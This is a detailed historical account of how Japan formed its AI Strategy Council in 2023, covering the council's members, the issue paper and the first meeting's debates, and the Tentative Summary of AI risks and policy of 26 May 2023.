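# The launch of Japan's AI Strategy Council and its first meeting on 11 May 2023

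## Why Japan formed the council, November 2022 to 10 May 2023

On 11 May 2023 Japan's prime minister, Fumio Kishida, opened the first meeting of the AI Strategy Council (AI戦略会議), a Cabinet Office panel of eight outside experts chaired by Yutaka Matsuo, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo. The meeting lasted forty minutes. With this meeting, the government made generative AI, the technology behind ChatGPT, a subject for the prime minister and his cabinet. It later pursued the same agenda in the G7's Hiroshima AI Process and Japan's AI Act of 2025.

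### An advisory panel and its footing

Japanese ministries routinely convene panels of academics, executives and lawyers (有識者会議, roughly "meetings of experts") before settling a policy. Officials write the papers, the members comment, and the panel often issues a report at the end. The panel cannot make rules or spend money, and its advice takes effect only if ministers write it into a cabinet decision, a budget or a bill.

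The AI Strategy Council was a panel of this kind. The minutes of its first meeting, *第1回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (Cabinet Office (内閣府), 2023), list the eight experts as members and the ministers separately, as participants from the government side. Kishida told the experts that he wanted to carry their results into the Integrated Innovation Strategy (the government's plan for science and technology), the annual economic and fiscal policy (骨太方針), and international rule-making. The ministers came to listen, and they kept the power to decide. Walter Sim (2023), in *AI programs like ChatGPT to be on G-7 agenda in Hiroshima*, therefore overstated the council's power when he called it "effectively a control tower for AI policy" and counted the ministers as part of it.

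The council's legal basis is less clear, and the best guide is the body it replaced. In July 2018 the Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council, a standing meeting of cabinet ministers under the chief cabinet secretary, gave itself the power to create expert panels on individual topics. The Cabinet Office's *「イノベーション政策強化推進のための有識者会議」の設置について* (2018) sets out the terms. The chief cabinet secretary picks the topics and members and names each panel's chair. The panels meet in private unless the chair decides otherwise, and the chair publishes an account of the discussion but may withhold some or all of it. The ministerial body is based on a prime minister's decision, which the Cabinet Office reproduced in *統合イノベーション戦略推進会議の設置について* (2021), so a prime minister can change the whole arrangement without going to parliament.

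The old AI Strategy Implementation Council (AI戦略実行会議) was formally one of these topic panels, as the full title of the Cabinet Office's *第８回 イノベーション政策強化推進のための有識者会議「ＡＩ戦略」（AI 戦略実行会議）議事要旨* (2021) shows. The new council probably took its place. A chart by the communications ministry (総務省), *新たなＡＩの検討体制*, shows the old panel, the new one and the ministerial body on a single page, and in June 2023 the ministers put the council's Tentative Summary on their own agenda, according to the Cabinet Office's *第１６回統合イノベーション戦略推進会議 議事要旨* (2023). But neither the chart nor the minutes of 11 May cite a founding decision, so the link to the 2018 terms is an inference. The chart does state the council's mandate, in one sentence that matches Kishida's words about government strategies and international rules almost exactly.

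### Generative AI, hard law and soft law

Generative AI produces text, images, sound or code. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a system that learns from a vast amount of text to predict which words come next. Predicting words in this way allows it to answer questions, summarise documents or write programs, but can also lead it to produce fluent statements that are false.

A question-and-answer sheet for ministries, *ChatGPT等の生成AIの業務利用に関する申合せに関するQ&A* (posted in 2024), acknowledges that generative AI has no clear definition. It offers a working definition, AI that learns from data and generates new, original and realistic products, and gives as examples ChatGPT, the image generator Stable Diffusion and, less obviously, the translation service DeepL. It excludes systems that output only numbers, such as forecasts, and systems that sort text into categories fixed in advance. The definition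 mattered because ministries had to report their uses of generative AI to a central team and get its agreement.

*生成ＡＩ時代の安全なＡＩ利活用環境整備について* (2023), by Ogura (小倉), a communications ministry official, describes the hopes and fears that drove the policy. AI might ease Japan's labour shortage and take over routine work such as summaries, translations and minutes. It might also leak confidential data, make cyberattacks more effective, spread disinformation, infringe copyright and disrupt jobs and schools.

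A government can respond to such risks with hard law, which is binding legislation, or with soft law, meaning guidelines, standards and voluntary codes without legal penalties. Officials can revise a guideline in months, while a statute may take years, and this speed is an important advantage when the technology changes every few weeks. The drawback is that companies can ignore a guideline without being fined. In spring 2023 the European Union was writing hard law for AI. Japan had relied on soft law for AI specifically, although its general statutes, such as those on copyright and personal information, also applied to AI companies.

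### What Japan already had

Japan already had voluntary principles and guidelines for AI when it formed the council. In March 2019 the government adopted the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI, which set out three values (human dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability) and seven principles. Under these principles, AI should serve people and respect their basic rights; people should have the education to use it; and those who build and run it should protect privacy, ensure security, keep competition fair, act with fairness, accountability and transparency, and support innovation. The communications ministry published draft guidelines for AI developers in 2017 and guidelines for users in 2019, and the economy ministry published guidance in 2021 on how companies should govern their AI systems.

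A series of national strategies accompanied the principles and dealt mostly with research, training and adoption. The ministerial body adopted AI Strategy 2019 on 11 June 2019. According to the Cabinet Office's *「ＡＩステアリングコミッティー」の開催について* (2019), the strategy aimed to strengthen a core group of public research centres at RIKEN (the national natural-science institute), AIST (industrial technology) and NICT (communications technology), and to build a network of universities and institutes around them. It also aimed to give every university and technical-college student, about half a million graduates a year, a basic grounding in data science and AI.

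A second strategy followed on 11 June 2021. Three months later the government was already working on a third, partly because AI policy abroad was speeding up, according to the Cabinet Office's *「新ＡＩ戦略検討会議」の開催について* (2021). AI Strategy 2022, published in April 2022, pressed for wider use of AI across society and added disaster and pandemic response to the list of aims. It came out seven months before ChatGPT, so none of the three strategies could take account of millions of office workers, pupils and civil servants using a foreign company's chatbot.

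The AI Strategy Implementation Council, which oversaw this work, had three members: Yuichiro Anzai, the chair and a former president of Keio University; Hiroaki Kitano of Sony's computer science laboratory; and Atsushi Shinjo, also of Keio. In September 2021 they approved the drafting group for the next strategy, their only agenda item, by circulating papers instead of meeting. Such a small body suited a research programme that changed every year or two. *Government's first AI Strategy Council meeting* (2023), a report carried by the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), described the new council as a reorganisation of this one, and Japan as behind other countries in developing, applying and making rules for generative AI. Only Kitano moved to the new council, which had eight seats and included people from law, publishing and the study of disinformation.

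### From ChatGPT to the party white paper

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Sim recounts that in March 2023 the opposition lawmaker Kazuma Nakatani used it to draft questions for Prime Minister Kishida about a Covid-19 bill, and the answer Kishida might give. In the Diet, Japan's parliament, Nakatani told Kishida that ChatGPT's answer was more sincere than his. Kishida replied that his own answer had been more specific, but acknowledged that AI could help officials handle more information.

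At least six cabinet ministers spoke in favor of ChatGPT as a way to raise productivity. The cities of Yokosuka and Kobe approved it for administrative work, the three largest banks began or planned trials, and a Panasonic unit made generative AI available to its 12,500 employees. But Sim also found that the governor of Tottori prefecture called delegating matters to a machine an affront to democracy, and that NEC and Hitachi, two of the country's biggest technology companies, were wary of the privacy and ethical risks. In early 2023, Japan was therefore already using generative AI widely but had no common view on the terms of use, which was a pressing reason to form a new body.

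The call for a new strategy came first from the governing Liberal Democratic Party. A project team in its digital-policy headquarters produced an AI white paper in April, and the party (自民党) set out its argument in *AI ホワイトペーパー（要旨）* (2023), a slide summary dated 13 April. Its five chapters amount to five recommendations:

- draw up a new national AI strategy;
- build up the domestic base for developing AI;
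- use AI thoroughly in public administration;
- encourage and support its use by private companies;
- take a new approach to regulation.

The party was less hostile to regulation than the ministers' enthusiasm might suggest. It warned that language models mix plausible falsehoods into their answers and could help spread sophisticated fakes, and it concluded that it was time to reconsider how closely Japan should align with American and European regulation. To show the scale of change, it quoted Matsuo, who thought the technology would probably affect nearly all existing white-collar work, and Kitano, who compared it to the invention of the combustion engine, the semiconductor and the internet. Both men were on the council four weeks later. The party's paper did not bind the government, but the overlap in people and themes makes it the closest thing to a blueprint for what followed.

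Kishida also met Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in April. According to Sim, Japan was the first country Altman visited in that role and Kishida the first world leader he met. The visit made AI more visible to the public, but its effect on policy is harder to trace, since Altman's name does not appear in the minutes of the AI Strategy Team's first meetings or the council's.

Events in Europe added to the sense that Japan had an opening. Italy had temporarily banned ChatGPT, and the EU was moving towards stricter rules. Sim reports that a Japanese government source, speaking to the *Asahi Shimbun* newspaper, compared Japan to a tortoise overtaking hares that regulation had put to sleep. That official, at least, saw light regulation as a way to catch up.

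### The AI Strategy Team and the G7 ministers

The government's first organisational step was the AI Strategy Team, a working-level group of officials from the Cabinet Secretariat, the Cabinet Office, the Digital Agency, the national cybersecurity centre, the privacy regulator and the ministries for communications, education and the economy. Hideki Murai, a special adviser to the prime minister, chaired its first meeting on 24 April, which seventeen people attended and which lasted twenty-five minutes. The Cabinet Office's *第１回 AI戦略チーム会合 議事要旨* (2023) lists the agenda items as precautions for using ChatGPT and similar tools, examples of how ministries used them or planned to, and preparations for the G7.

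This was more administrative than strategic. The officials confirmed that existing government security rules would govern the use of generative AI, and left a committee of senior officials on digital policy to formalize this in an agreement between ministries. The communications ministry then explained where AI would fit into the coming meeting of G7 digital ministers. Japan held the G7 presidency in 2023, so it would have to lead an international discussion on generative AI within days, before it had worked out a position at home.

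The digital ministers met in Takasaki, north-west of Tokyo, on the last weekend of April. ChatGPT dominated the talks, Asia News Network (2023) reported, and one participant described the discussions as "very intense". In their declaration, the ministers said AI policies and regulations should be "risk-based and forward-looking". Two Japanese ministers later summarised the results in written statements for the council's first meeting, which the Cabinet Office attached to the minutes. Yasutoshi Nishimura, the economy minister, listed five principles for governing emerging technologies, including generative AI: the rule of law, due process, democracy, respect for human rights, and using the opportunities for innovation. Takeaki Matsumoto, the communications minister, pointed to an action plan to make countries' AI governance systems interoperable, meaning they could work together without being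 identical.

The agreement on interoperability was useful to Japan because it let a country with guidelines and a bloc with binding legislation both claim to be following the G7 line. Matsumoto also reported that the G7 had agreed to create a forum to discuss generative AI, the decision with the most immediate consequences. He promised to set it up quickly and to lead it as chair, with the leaders' summit in Hiroshima less than three weeks away.

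The AI Strategy Team met again on 8 May, this time for an hour and with a wider agenda. According to the Cabinet Office's *第2回 AI戦略チーム会合 議事要旨* (2023), the communications ministry reported on the Takasaki meeting, the education ministry explained how it would approach AI in schools, the economy and communications ministries described use by private companies, and the Digital Agency presented the draft agreement on use in government offices. The officials then discussed risks and agreed that ministries should check their plans for generative AI with the team in advance. The first three applicants, the Digital Agency and the economy and agriculture ministries, got approval a week later, according to the Cabinet Office's *第3回 AI戦略チーム会合 議事要旨* (2023).

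In two weeks the team had moved from discussing office rules for ChatGPT to discussing schools, industry and foreign regulation. Officials from different ministries have different interests in these subjects, and no researchers, lawyers or company founders attended the team's meetings.

### The announcement of 9 May

The next day Kishida invited six people in their thirties and forties who worked on AI to a round-table at his office. One of them, the 32-year-old AI specialist Takahiro Anno, spoke to him in Kishida's own voice, using software that imitated its sound, tone and pitch after, by Sim's account, just two hours of machine learning. The stunt was relevant to the discussion, which included disinformation, because it showed Kishida how little work it took to fake his voice.

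Jiji Press (時事通信), in *AI戦略会議を新設 有識者・関係府省で* (2023), quoted one guest, Daisuke Okanohara, who runs an AI company, as urging the government to build up knowledge of the risks so that people could use AI safely. Another guest, Fumiko Kudo, who headed an organisation with ties to the World Economic Forum, asked for international rules. Kishida used the occasion to announce a "strategy council" of experts and ministry officials. He told the guests that the government would weigh AI's potential against its risks, and that much would depend on whether it could keep up with the field.

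The council met less than two days later, with eight members and a prepared paper on the main issues. Officials could hardly have arranged this in that time, so the plan must have been well advanced before Kishida met his guests. Besides the summit, Jiji Press's report of the opening session, *AI戦略会議が初会合 岸田首相「可能性とリスクに対応」* (2023), gives another reason for the hurry, which is that the government was due to adopt its annual economic policy in June and Kishida wanted it to cover AI. Kishida also now described Murai's team as subordinate to the council, although the team had met twice before the council existed.

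## The first meeting, 11 May 2023

The council met from 9:30 to 10:10 on a Thursday morning in the large hall of the prime minister's office. Matsuo opened by saying he wanted to sort through the issues AI raised to set the scope of later discussions. Hideki Murai, who moderated, presented the issue paper, the members commented one after another, and Kishida closed. Each member could have spoken for about four minutes at most. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes, officials handed out the ministers' remarks in writing instead of having them speak, to keep the meeting moving.

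Officials left the members' names out of the minutes, so guessing who said what is risky. For example, one speaker repeated the comparison with the combustion engine that Kitano had made in the Liberal Democratic Party's white paper, but the last speaker made much the same comparison. Other evidence identifies the speaker only for the remarks on Japan's trade deficit.

### Who had a seat

Four of the eight members were academics. Matsuo and Yoshihiro Kawahara were professors of engineering at the University of Tokyo, Arisa Ema was an associate professor at its Institute for Future Initiatives, and Shinichi Yamaguchi was an associate professor at the Center for Global Communications of the International University of Japan. Atsushi Okada was a lawyer at Mori Hamada & Matsumoto. Kitano headed Sony Research, Yohei Sadoshima headed Cork, an agency for manga artists and novelists, and Kunihiro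 Tanaka headed Sakura Internet, which sells cloud computing.

On the government side, Kishida attended with Sanae Takaichi (science and technology policy), Koichi Tani (cybersecurity), Takeaki Matsumoto (communications) and Yasutoshi Nishimura (economy). Officials also listed a deputy for Nishimura, so Nishimura may have stayed for only part of the meeting. The digital minister, Taro Kono, and the education minister, Keiko Nagaoka, sent deputies. The Cabinet Office's member list has the note "first meeting only" beside Kishida's name.

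No one on the council represented a consumer group or a trade union. The government could have found consumer representatives on the communications ministry's older AI panel. That panel's June 2023 list of forty members includes the secretary-general of the housewives' federation (主婦連合会, a consumer organisation), a member of a telecoms consumer network and the head of a group on older people and technology, but no union representative. Matsuo was also on that panel. The Cabinet Office's council on the Social Principles included people from the Japan Medical Association and a non-profit, alongside Kitano and Ema.

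A seat for a consumer group would hardly have made the council too large for every member to comment in forty minutes, and three of the eight seats went to a single university. When the government later set up an expert panel under Japan's AI Act, it kept all eight members and added eight more, but the panel still has no consumer or labour organisation. The housewives' federation was still on the communications ministry's AI governance panel in August 2026.

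Business interests are more awkward, because Tanaka's company, Sakura, stood to gain if the state paid for compute. On 16 June 2023, five weeks after the meeting, the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) announced a grant to Sakura of up to 6.8 billion yen for its cloud programme, according to Global Trade Alert's *Japan* (2023). In April 2024 the ministry offered up to 72.5 billion yen to five AI compute projects, including up to 50.1 billion for Sakura, according to METI's *Approval of Plans for Ensuring a Stable Supply of Cloud Programs* (2024). The Digital Agency also chose Sakura's cloud for government use in November 2023, on condition that it meet 305 technical requirements, and the selection became unconditional in March 2026, according to SAKURA internet (2026).

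Matsuo had been an outside director of SoftBank Group since 2019, a post he listed in his slides, *生成AIの動向と日本の展望* (2024). METI certified the AI computing platform of the group's telecoms subsidiary, SoftBank Corp., in July 2023, according to SoftBank (2023). Arab News reported that in May 2024 the ministry offered SoftBank Corp. up to 42.1 billion yen for a supercomputer, which the company would have to open to start-ups developing generative AI.

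These awards do not show that the council steered money to its members' companies. METI made the decisions, and Nishimura's written statement of 11 May shows that he already planned to spend the previous year's supplementary budget on compute, partly through aid to private firms. Sakura's first grant came in the second round of applications to the scheme. The larger awards of 2024 are harder to separate from the council's advice, because by then its members had told the government in the Tentative Summary that compute and data mattered most. METI's April 2024 notice does not mention Tanaka's seat on the council, and the minutes of 11 May contain no declaration of interests, so neither document explains how the government kept a supplier's advice separate from its application for funds.

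### The issue paper

The issue paper, *AIを巡る主な論点* (2023), has eight slides and is written almost entirely as questions. The first questions are about use: whether Japan was slow to adopt AI, what companies, schools and public offices should watch for when adopting it, and which laws and business customs stood in the way. The paper suggests wide use, with care over personal and confidential data. It also suggests that schools might need some guideline, because pupils could get wrong answers, teachers might not recognise AI-written work, and the habit of thinking might weaken.

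The slide's evidence that Japan lagged was a Boston Consulting Group survey of companies from 2018, four years before ChatGPT was released. One council member, however, said that Japanese users had welcomed ChatGPT and were quickly finding applications for it. Both could be true, since factories may be slow to install AI systems even if people quickly start using a free chatbot.

Concerns and risks came second, and took up the longest list:

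- violations of privacy and use in crime;
- leaks of confidential information and more sophisticated cyberattacks;
- the spread of mistaken, false or slanted information;
- threats to intellectual property;
- how to secure transparency;
- who bears responsibility when people use AI;
- how to respond to rule-making abroad and to international standards.

In the officials' examples, a chatbot might explain how to make a weapon or run a fraud, or produce something that closely resembles a work in its training data. The officials proposed to collect cases from abroad and ask specialists whether Japan's existing laws and guidelines could deal with them. They did not rank the risks or list the loss of human control over AI among them. An annex briefly described foreign responses: Italy's data regulator had lifted its ban on ChatGPT after OpenAI made changes, Britain was putting about £900 million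 into large-scale compute, and China had drafted rules that would make companies submit a safety assessment to the authorities before offering generative AI to the public.

The third question was whether Japan had fallen behind in developing AI and, if so, what it should strengthen. The officials described a cycle in which those with money build large models, the models attract data, and the data make even larger models possible. Falling behind could therefore hurt every industry that uses AI.

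A chart of model sizes illustrated the gap. It measured size in parameters, the numbers a model learns during training, on a scale where each step was a tenfold increase. Models from two Japanese companies, rinna (1.3 billion parameters) and ABEJA (13 billion), were near the bottom. OpenAI's GPT-3, already three years old, had 175 billion, about 135 times as many as rinna's model and 13 times as many as ABEJA's. The officials put a question mark for GPT-4, whose size OpenAI had not published.

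The chart may have made Japan's position look clearer than it was. It also included a Japanese-language version of HyperCLOVA with 82 billion parameters, nearly half the size of GPT-3. Size is also only a rough guide to ability. One member told the meeting that researchers were now concentrating on compact models, trained on better data with less computation, that could match or beat much larger ones. The member added that several new ones had come out that day at a conference in San Francisco.

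### Law, guidelines and approval before release

The most developed argument of the morning concerned regulation. One member said it was unproductive to debate hard law as a simple yes or no. Binding rules need not hold back innovation if they fit the problem, and rules aimed at serious human rights violations, threats to national security or interference in democracy could help companies by making their legal position clear in advance. But the member also thought it naive to expect a statute to solve everything. Lawmakers could no longer list in detail what a fast-changing technology may and may not do, so they would probably rely more on principles, and companies would have to judge more of the risks themselves.

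The same speaker criticised Japanese law in general, saying that legislators define offences and duties so minutely that the law falls behind, leaving some harmful conduct unregulated and some harmless conduct restricted. The speaker also said that many problems now attributed to generative AI predated it, and that the council should separate these from the problems AI had created. Fraud or defamation, for example, might require changes to general law rather than an AI law.

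Another contributor recorded in the minutes leaned further towards guidelines, wanting Japan to rely on soft law as far as possible and keep in step with other countries. This would start from work in the joint technical committee of ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, where Japanese specialists already took part. The contributor also wanted Japan to use existing statutes where they were enough, then work out what they failed to cover. Both positions allow for new law, but the second does so only once someone has found a gap. A government following the first would start by asking which harms are grave enough to justify binding rules now, while one following the second could put off that question for years.

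A stricter idea, approval before release, came up only when a member described a World Economic Forum meeting on generative AI held two weeks before. Many participants there preferred "responsible development" by companies to binding regulation, but some argued that developers should go through something like the approval process for medicines and release a system only after establishing its safety. The member did not endorse this, but wanted Japan to work out development methods and procedures that would assure safety. Prior checks had serious backing in May 2023, as China's draft rules in the annex showed, but the minutes contain no discussion of how an approval system might work or who would run it.

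The EU was moving faster towards binding AI law. On the day of the meeting, two European Parliament committees approved their version of the EU's AI Act, according to *ChatGPT等のLLM、生成AIに関する国の政策の動向について(国外編)*, a policy post by the Japanese online marketplace Mercari.

### A Japanese model, and how to pay for it

Several members wanted Japan to build its own large models, for different reasons. One argued that doing so would help Japan regulate AI. Companies could build good services on foreign models for now, the member said, but people who had never developed such a system did not really understand it. If officials wrote safety standards for systems they had only observed from outside, they might stifle useful technology without making anyone safer. Researchers believed that new abilities emerged in models of GPT-3's size, above 175 billion parameters, so the member wanted Japan to build at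 least one that large, study how it worked, and use that experience to inform policy.

The argument is plausible. Regulators who can examine a model's training data and rerun its training will know things that a user cannot. But the member did not explain how engineers' knowledge would reach the officials drafting guidelines, and a regulator might get much of it by hiring engineers or getting access to a foreign company's model. The scale turned out to be achievable. Matsuo's slides from 2024 show that a Japanese research group had begun work on a model of 175 billion parameters using public compute at AIST, and SoftBank (2025) reported that its subsidiary SB Intuitions built models of about 460 billion parameters in the 2024 fiscal year.

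Funding was harder because of the budget calendar. JST's report describes the ordinary cycle, in which ministries request funds in the summer and projects start the following fiscal year. One member warned that the field would look completely different by the time a state project had received its budget and run for a year or two. Another doubted that a top-down national project suited the work at all, since academics trying to explain how models work and companies trying to sell them have different timetables. Members wanted flexible funding, shared compute and room for trial and error. They also suggested that Japan contribute open models and good data, and prepare for the designs that would follow the current ones. One added that Japanese researchers so rarely attended the closed forums where the field's leading figures talk that others did not count Japan as a player.

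Tanaka made a commercial argument. The minutes do not name him, but the speaker mentioned working with the Software Association and having listed a company on the stock exchange eighteen years earlier. Both details fit the CV in Tanaka's paper for the council's next meeting, where he repeated the argument. He said Japan had a deficit of 4.7 trillion yen in information-related trade, which cloud services alone could bring close to 10 trillion by 2030, and that the country was growing poorer as it digitised. It had gifted researchers, creators and founders but no industry to match, he said, and should build cloud infrastructure good enough to attract foreign researchers, then export the resulting services.

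His figures were different in the paper he submitted fifteen days later, which put the current deficit in IT services at about 3 trillion yen and the 2030 forecast for cloud services at about 8 trillion, perhaps because he was using a narrower definition. The 4.7 trillion was the digital deficit for 2022, a figure that SAKURA internet (2023) took from the *Nikkei* newspaper. He was right that the deficit would grow. It reached 6.7 trillion yen in 2024, according to a METI official's slides, *日本のAI産業競争力確保とAIセーフティ* (Tsuruoka, 2025). But Tsuruoka traces it to foreign video streaming and online advertising as well as computing services, and a Japanese language model would not reduce what households spend on American streaming services. Building data centres in Japan also requires imports. SoftBank, for example, was to spend its subsidy on chips from the American company Nvidia.

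### Disinformation and creative work

On false information, one member recalled that after flooding in Shizuoka prefecture in 2022, someone had posted false reports with AI-made images, which spread on social media. The member also described a foreign company that sold opinion manipulation as a service, using large numbers of accounts with AI-generated profile photographs, and warned that text generators combined with automated accounts would make such campaigns far more common. The member proposed giving everyone detection tools, so that anyone could upload a picture and see the probability that AI had made it. Such tools would help with crude fakes, but less with an image they rated 60 per cent likely to be artificial, and they would not catch an authentic photograph with a false caption. The member also wanted better public education about AI, covering its benefits as much as its dangers.

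Another member discussed the false answers that language models give by accident. The member said that the randomness behind these answers also makes AI's stories and pictures interesting, and that developers would have to tune each system to its purpose.

A member reported that AI could not yet replace artists and writers but was already cutting their working hours sharply and giving them more time to experiment. It was uncertain whether Japan would gain, since its creators might do better work or competitors elsewhere might use the same tools to overtake them. The concern was competitiveness, and copyright hardly came up. The final speaker mentioned creators' rights among the risks to consider but did not discuss whether companies should need permission to train AI on creators' work.

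One member said that AI also raised the question of what kind of society people wanted to live in, and that the government should involve the public in answering it. Nobody else in the minutes took up the suggestion.

### The ministers' papers and Kishida's instruction

In their written statements, the ministers described what their ministries had already planned. Nagaoka's officials were consulting specialists on guidance for schools. Matsumoto offered the Japanese-language data held by NICT, the national communications institute, and promised educational material on AI for the public within the fiscal year. Kono wanted to prepare government data for use in AI. Nishimura proposed enlarging AIST's computing facility and supporting startups that wanted to build large models. He insisted that Japanese people had the creativity to develop AI as well as use it.

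Takaichi disagreed with the gloomy tone of the issue paper. She thought the standard of Japanese AI research, including research on large general-purpose models, was by no means low. In her view, other countries had done better at investing heavily and quickly in an unproven technology, which brought them talent, compute and data and turned research into products. One council member had said flatly that Japan's research and development was behind. If the science was weak, the government should fund laboratories and doctoral students, whereas if she was right, Japan lacked capital and people willing to risk it. Tanaka's remarks about talent without an industry support her view, as does the officials' chart, which compared the size of models rather than the quality of ideas. Her own proposals, however, were for research into AI that learns from little data, cites its sources and withholds inaccurate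 answers.

Kishida did not settle any of these disagreements. He said that no country was only promoting or only regulating AI, and that each was looking for a balance to suit its circumstances. He also said that Japan, as G7 chair, had to lead in building a common understanding and making rules. The press focused on this last point. Kyodo's report, carried by Nordot, opened with his pledge to lead on international rules, and The Japan Times also quoted him on it. Neither Kyodo nor Jiji Press mentioned domestic models or compute, although the members had been most specific about those subjects.

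Kishida then instructed the AI Strategy Team to have the ministries work closely together under Murai and promptly examine a wide range of fields, taking account of the morning's discussion, to make the most of AI and deal with its risks. The council would continue its discussions based on that work. Kishida set no date for the results, although the Hiroshima summit would open in eight days. The results were to inform the Integrated Innovation Strategy, the June economic policy and international rules.

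## The Tentative Summary of AI Issues, 12 to 26 May 2023

### Fifteen days of drafting

Kishida had asked for quick results, and the council's members adopted a paper on 26 May, fifteen days after their first meeting. Officials did much of the groundwork. On 15 May the AI Strategy Team met for fifty minutes, heard a report on the council's first meeting and began discussing how to sum up the issues. The Agency for Cultural Affairs also explained how copyright law, which it administers, applied to AI.

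The team met again for an hour on 22 May, the day after the Hiroshima summit ended. According to the Cabinet Office's *第4回 AI戦略チーム会合 議事要旨* (2023), the foreign ministry reported on the G7's results and the officials discussed the coming paper again. They also shared their findings so far on how generative AI companies handled data. They did not finish that inquiry in time for the Tentative Summary, so the members wrote in it that the team was still checking.

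The council's second meeting began at 17:00 on 26 May and lasted an hour. Kishida did not attend. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes, Murai presented a full draft, which was accompanied by an outline in provisional English. After the official meeting, the members met without the ministers from 18:20 to 20:20, argued over the wording, made changes that the minutes do not specify, and adopted the final text. Kitano attended only this second session.

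The members wrote that they had compiled the paper after intensive discussions with the AI Strategy Team. Officials probably drafted much of the text, since the team had worked on it twice before the council saw it, but the members made the final decisions on it.

The eight members presented the Tentative Summary, a non-binding document bearing their names, as their expert account of the issues at the end of May 2023. They hoped it would be useful to officials and help public debate. Takaichi promised the members that she would work it into the government's policy documents, and three days later the team discussed next steps, according to *第5回 AI戦略チーム会合 議事要旨* (2023).

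### Existing law first

The members left the government's AI strategy and Social Principles in place and asked what generative AI had changed. They concluded that anyone could now produce deceptive material and that use of the technology was growing explosively worldwide.

The members wanted the people who build, sell and use AI to act first, by assessing their own risks and following existing laws and guidelines. Where those rules could deal with a risk that had already appeared, the government should quickly make them known. Where they might fall short, it should study other countries' responses and consider new measures. It should monitor risks that had not yet appeared with the help of specialists, and take part in international discussions. The members wanted to avoid excessive regulation, but they also repeated a warning that one of them had given on 11 May against treating hard law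 and soft law as an either-or choice.

This order of steps is sensible, since a new statute is wasted effort if an existing one already covers the harm. But the members did not explain how to establish that existing law had fallen short, who would decide, or by when. For both crime and disinformation, they used an identical sentence to suggest that the government consider a response if current law proved insufficient. The wording reads as formulaic, and the members gave no example of a case the law had failed to cover.

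The Tentative Summary also called for technology to deal with some of the problems that technology causes. It cited harmful-content filters in browsers, spam filters in email programs and driver-assistance systems in cars. Developers might similarly build AI that removes unsuitable output, or systems that rate how trustworthy content is based on its source. The examples are fair, although traffic law is still needed alongside driver assistance.

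Finally, the members listed not using AI as a risk. They repeated from the first meeting that people who do not develop AI may not understand its risks. If Japan had no competitive suppliers, foreign companies could cut off its AI services, and its digital deficit would grow. The members put that deficit at about 4 trillion yen, between the two figures Tanaka gave the council that month. Japan's productivity might also fall behind that of other countries.

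### The seven risks

The members named seven risks. They cited statutes for crime and disinformation and referred to copyright law in general terms, but named no law for the other four.

| Risk | Law or guidance cited | Action proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks of confidential information and misuse of personal data | No statute; a government guidebook on camera images | Developers and providers disclose how they handle data; the government checks the services it uses and considers how advanced AI should treat information |
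| Easier and more sophisticated crime | Penal Code (fraud and computer fraud); laws on unauthorised computer access, weapons manufacture and cannabis | Rely on these laws and consider more if they fall short; encourage software that blocks harmful answers |
| Disinformation that destabilises society | Penal Code (defamation, damage to credit, obstruction of business) | Rely on these laws and consider more if they fall short; encourage tools that detect fakes or stop them circulating |
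| More sophisticated cyberattacks | None | Collect and share information on types of attack; use AI for defence |
| AI in schools | None | Education ministry to aim for guidelines before the summer; review teaching about AI |
| Copyright infringement | Copyright law | Explain the current law; clarify open questions with specialists |
| Unemployment | None | Gather research on jobs; consider retraining and help in moving between jobs |

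The summary's omission of privacy law is surprising, because Japan has a general statute on personal information and the members described the danger well. People reveal more when talking to a chatbot than in search keywords, and a provider could use what it infers about them to sell advertising. The members asked companies to disclose how they handle data, but acknowledged that it might be hard to check whether a company followed its own rules.

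On crime, the Tentative Summary compared chatbots with search engines, which can also lead people to instructions for making weapons or drugs. It said that an ordinary person could get this information more easily from a chatbot, and that the information was harder to delete from one.

Days before the 26 May meeting, a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon spread online and briefly moved share prices. According to Yamaguchi's slides for the meeting, an account posing as part of Bloomberg had posted it, and a major Indian television channel had broadcast the story by mistake. The offences that the members cited protect reputations, credit and business operations, and a false story about an election may harm none of these. The members mentioned elections as a target of disinformation but cited no election law.

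The members expected AI to give hackers new targets as well as new weapons. They shared the concerns about schools in the issue paper, but thought teachers could also use AI to adapt lessons to each pupil and reduce their own workload. They noted that people had long expected automation to take over inspection and checking jobs, and that generative AI now caused similar worry about writing, image-making and possibly the professions. They proposed studying the effect on jobs but did not estimate its size.

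By September 2023 the communications ministry was presenting the same seven items as problems that existing principles could not fully handle and that called for new rules. This went further than the members, who for most of the seven had left open whether existing rules would be enough.

### Use, compute and data

The Tentative Summary opens with a blind parent who could not read the notices a child brought home from primary school until a start-up built an AI tool to summarise them. The members thought Japan was well suited to generative AI because it had a shrinking workforce, a strong research base and a public that had grown up with friendly robots such as Doraemon and Astro Boy. They also reported an opinion that the ingenuity needed to write good instructions for a chatbot suits Japanese people. The labour shortage is a solid reason to expect demand, and a much stronger one than the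 public's familiarity with fictional robots.

To spread the use of AI, the members wanted systems that let hospitals, care homes, public offices, schools, banks and factories share data reliably. They also wanted investment in start-ups, revised standards for digital skills, and teaching material on AI for all ages. They thought central government should use AI first to show others what was possible. Several ministries were already running trials with public information, and officials planned workshops and small test projects.

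On development, the members tried to settle an argument from the first meeting. They judged that, apart from the United States and China, no country was far ahead of Japan technically, although Japan had built few large models. They wrote that the government's most important job was to provide compute and data:

- Compute in Japan fell overwhelmingly short of what developers needed, so the government should support its expansion as quickly as possible.
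- Electricity would be the next obstacle. The members suggested using regional data centres and renewable power, and hastening the development of energy-saving chips.
- Public bodies should give Japanese companies and academics access to their data, with due regard for copyright, and national research institutes should lead in assembling data in Japanese.

The council members wanted private developers rather than the state to build the models. They thought government support should be fast, flexible and concentrated, so that the government did not slow development. Developers would first catch up with the state of the art, then train skilled people and eventually compete abroad. The members expected developers who took public support to accept more responsibility for transparency and dealing with risks. That condition could have given the government influence over developers without a new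 law, but the members did not specify what a developer would have to disclose or what would happen if it refused.

### What changed from the issue paper

Officials had put the use of AI first in the issue paper, but the members moved risks to the front. They said that policy on risks was a large part of what a government could usefully do, both to help people already in difficulty and to let developers work freely. They described the measures as guardrails that would encourage the development and use of AI, so the new order does not mean that they had become more wary of it.

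The members added schools and unemployment to the list of risks. The issue paper had covered schools under the use of AI. Unemployment was new, since officials had mentioned AI's effect on work only as a remedy for labour shortages.

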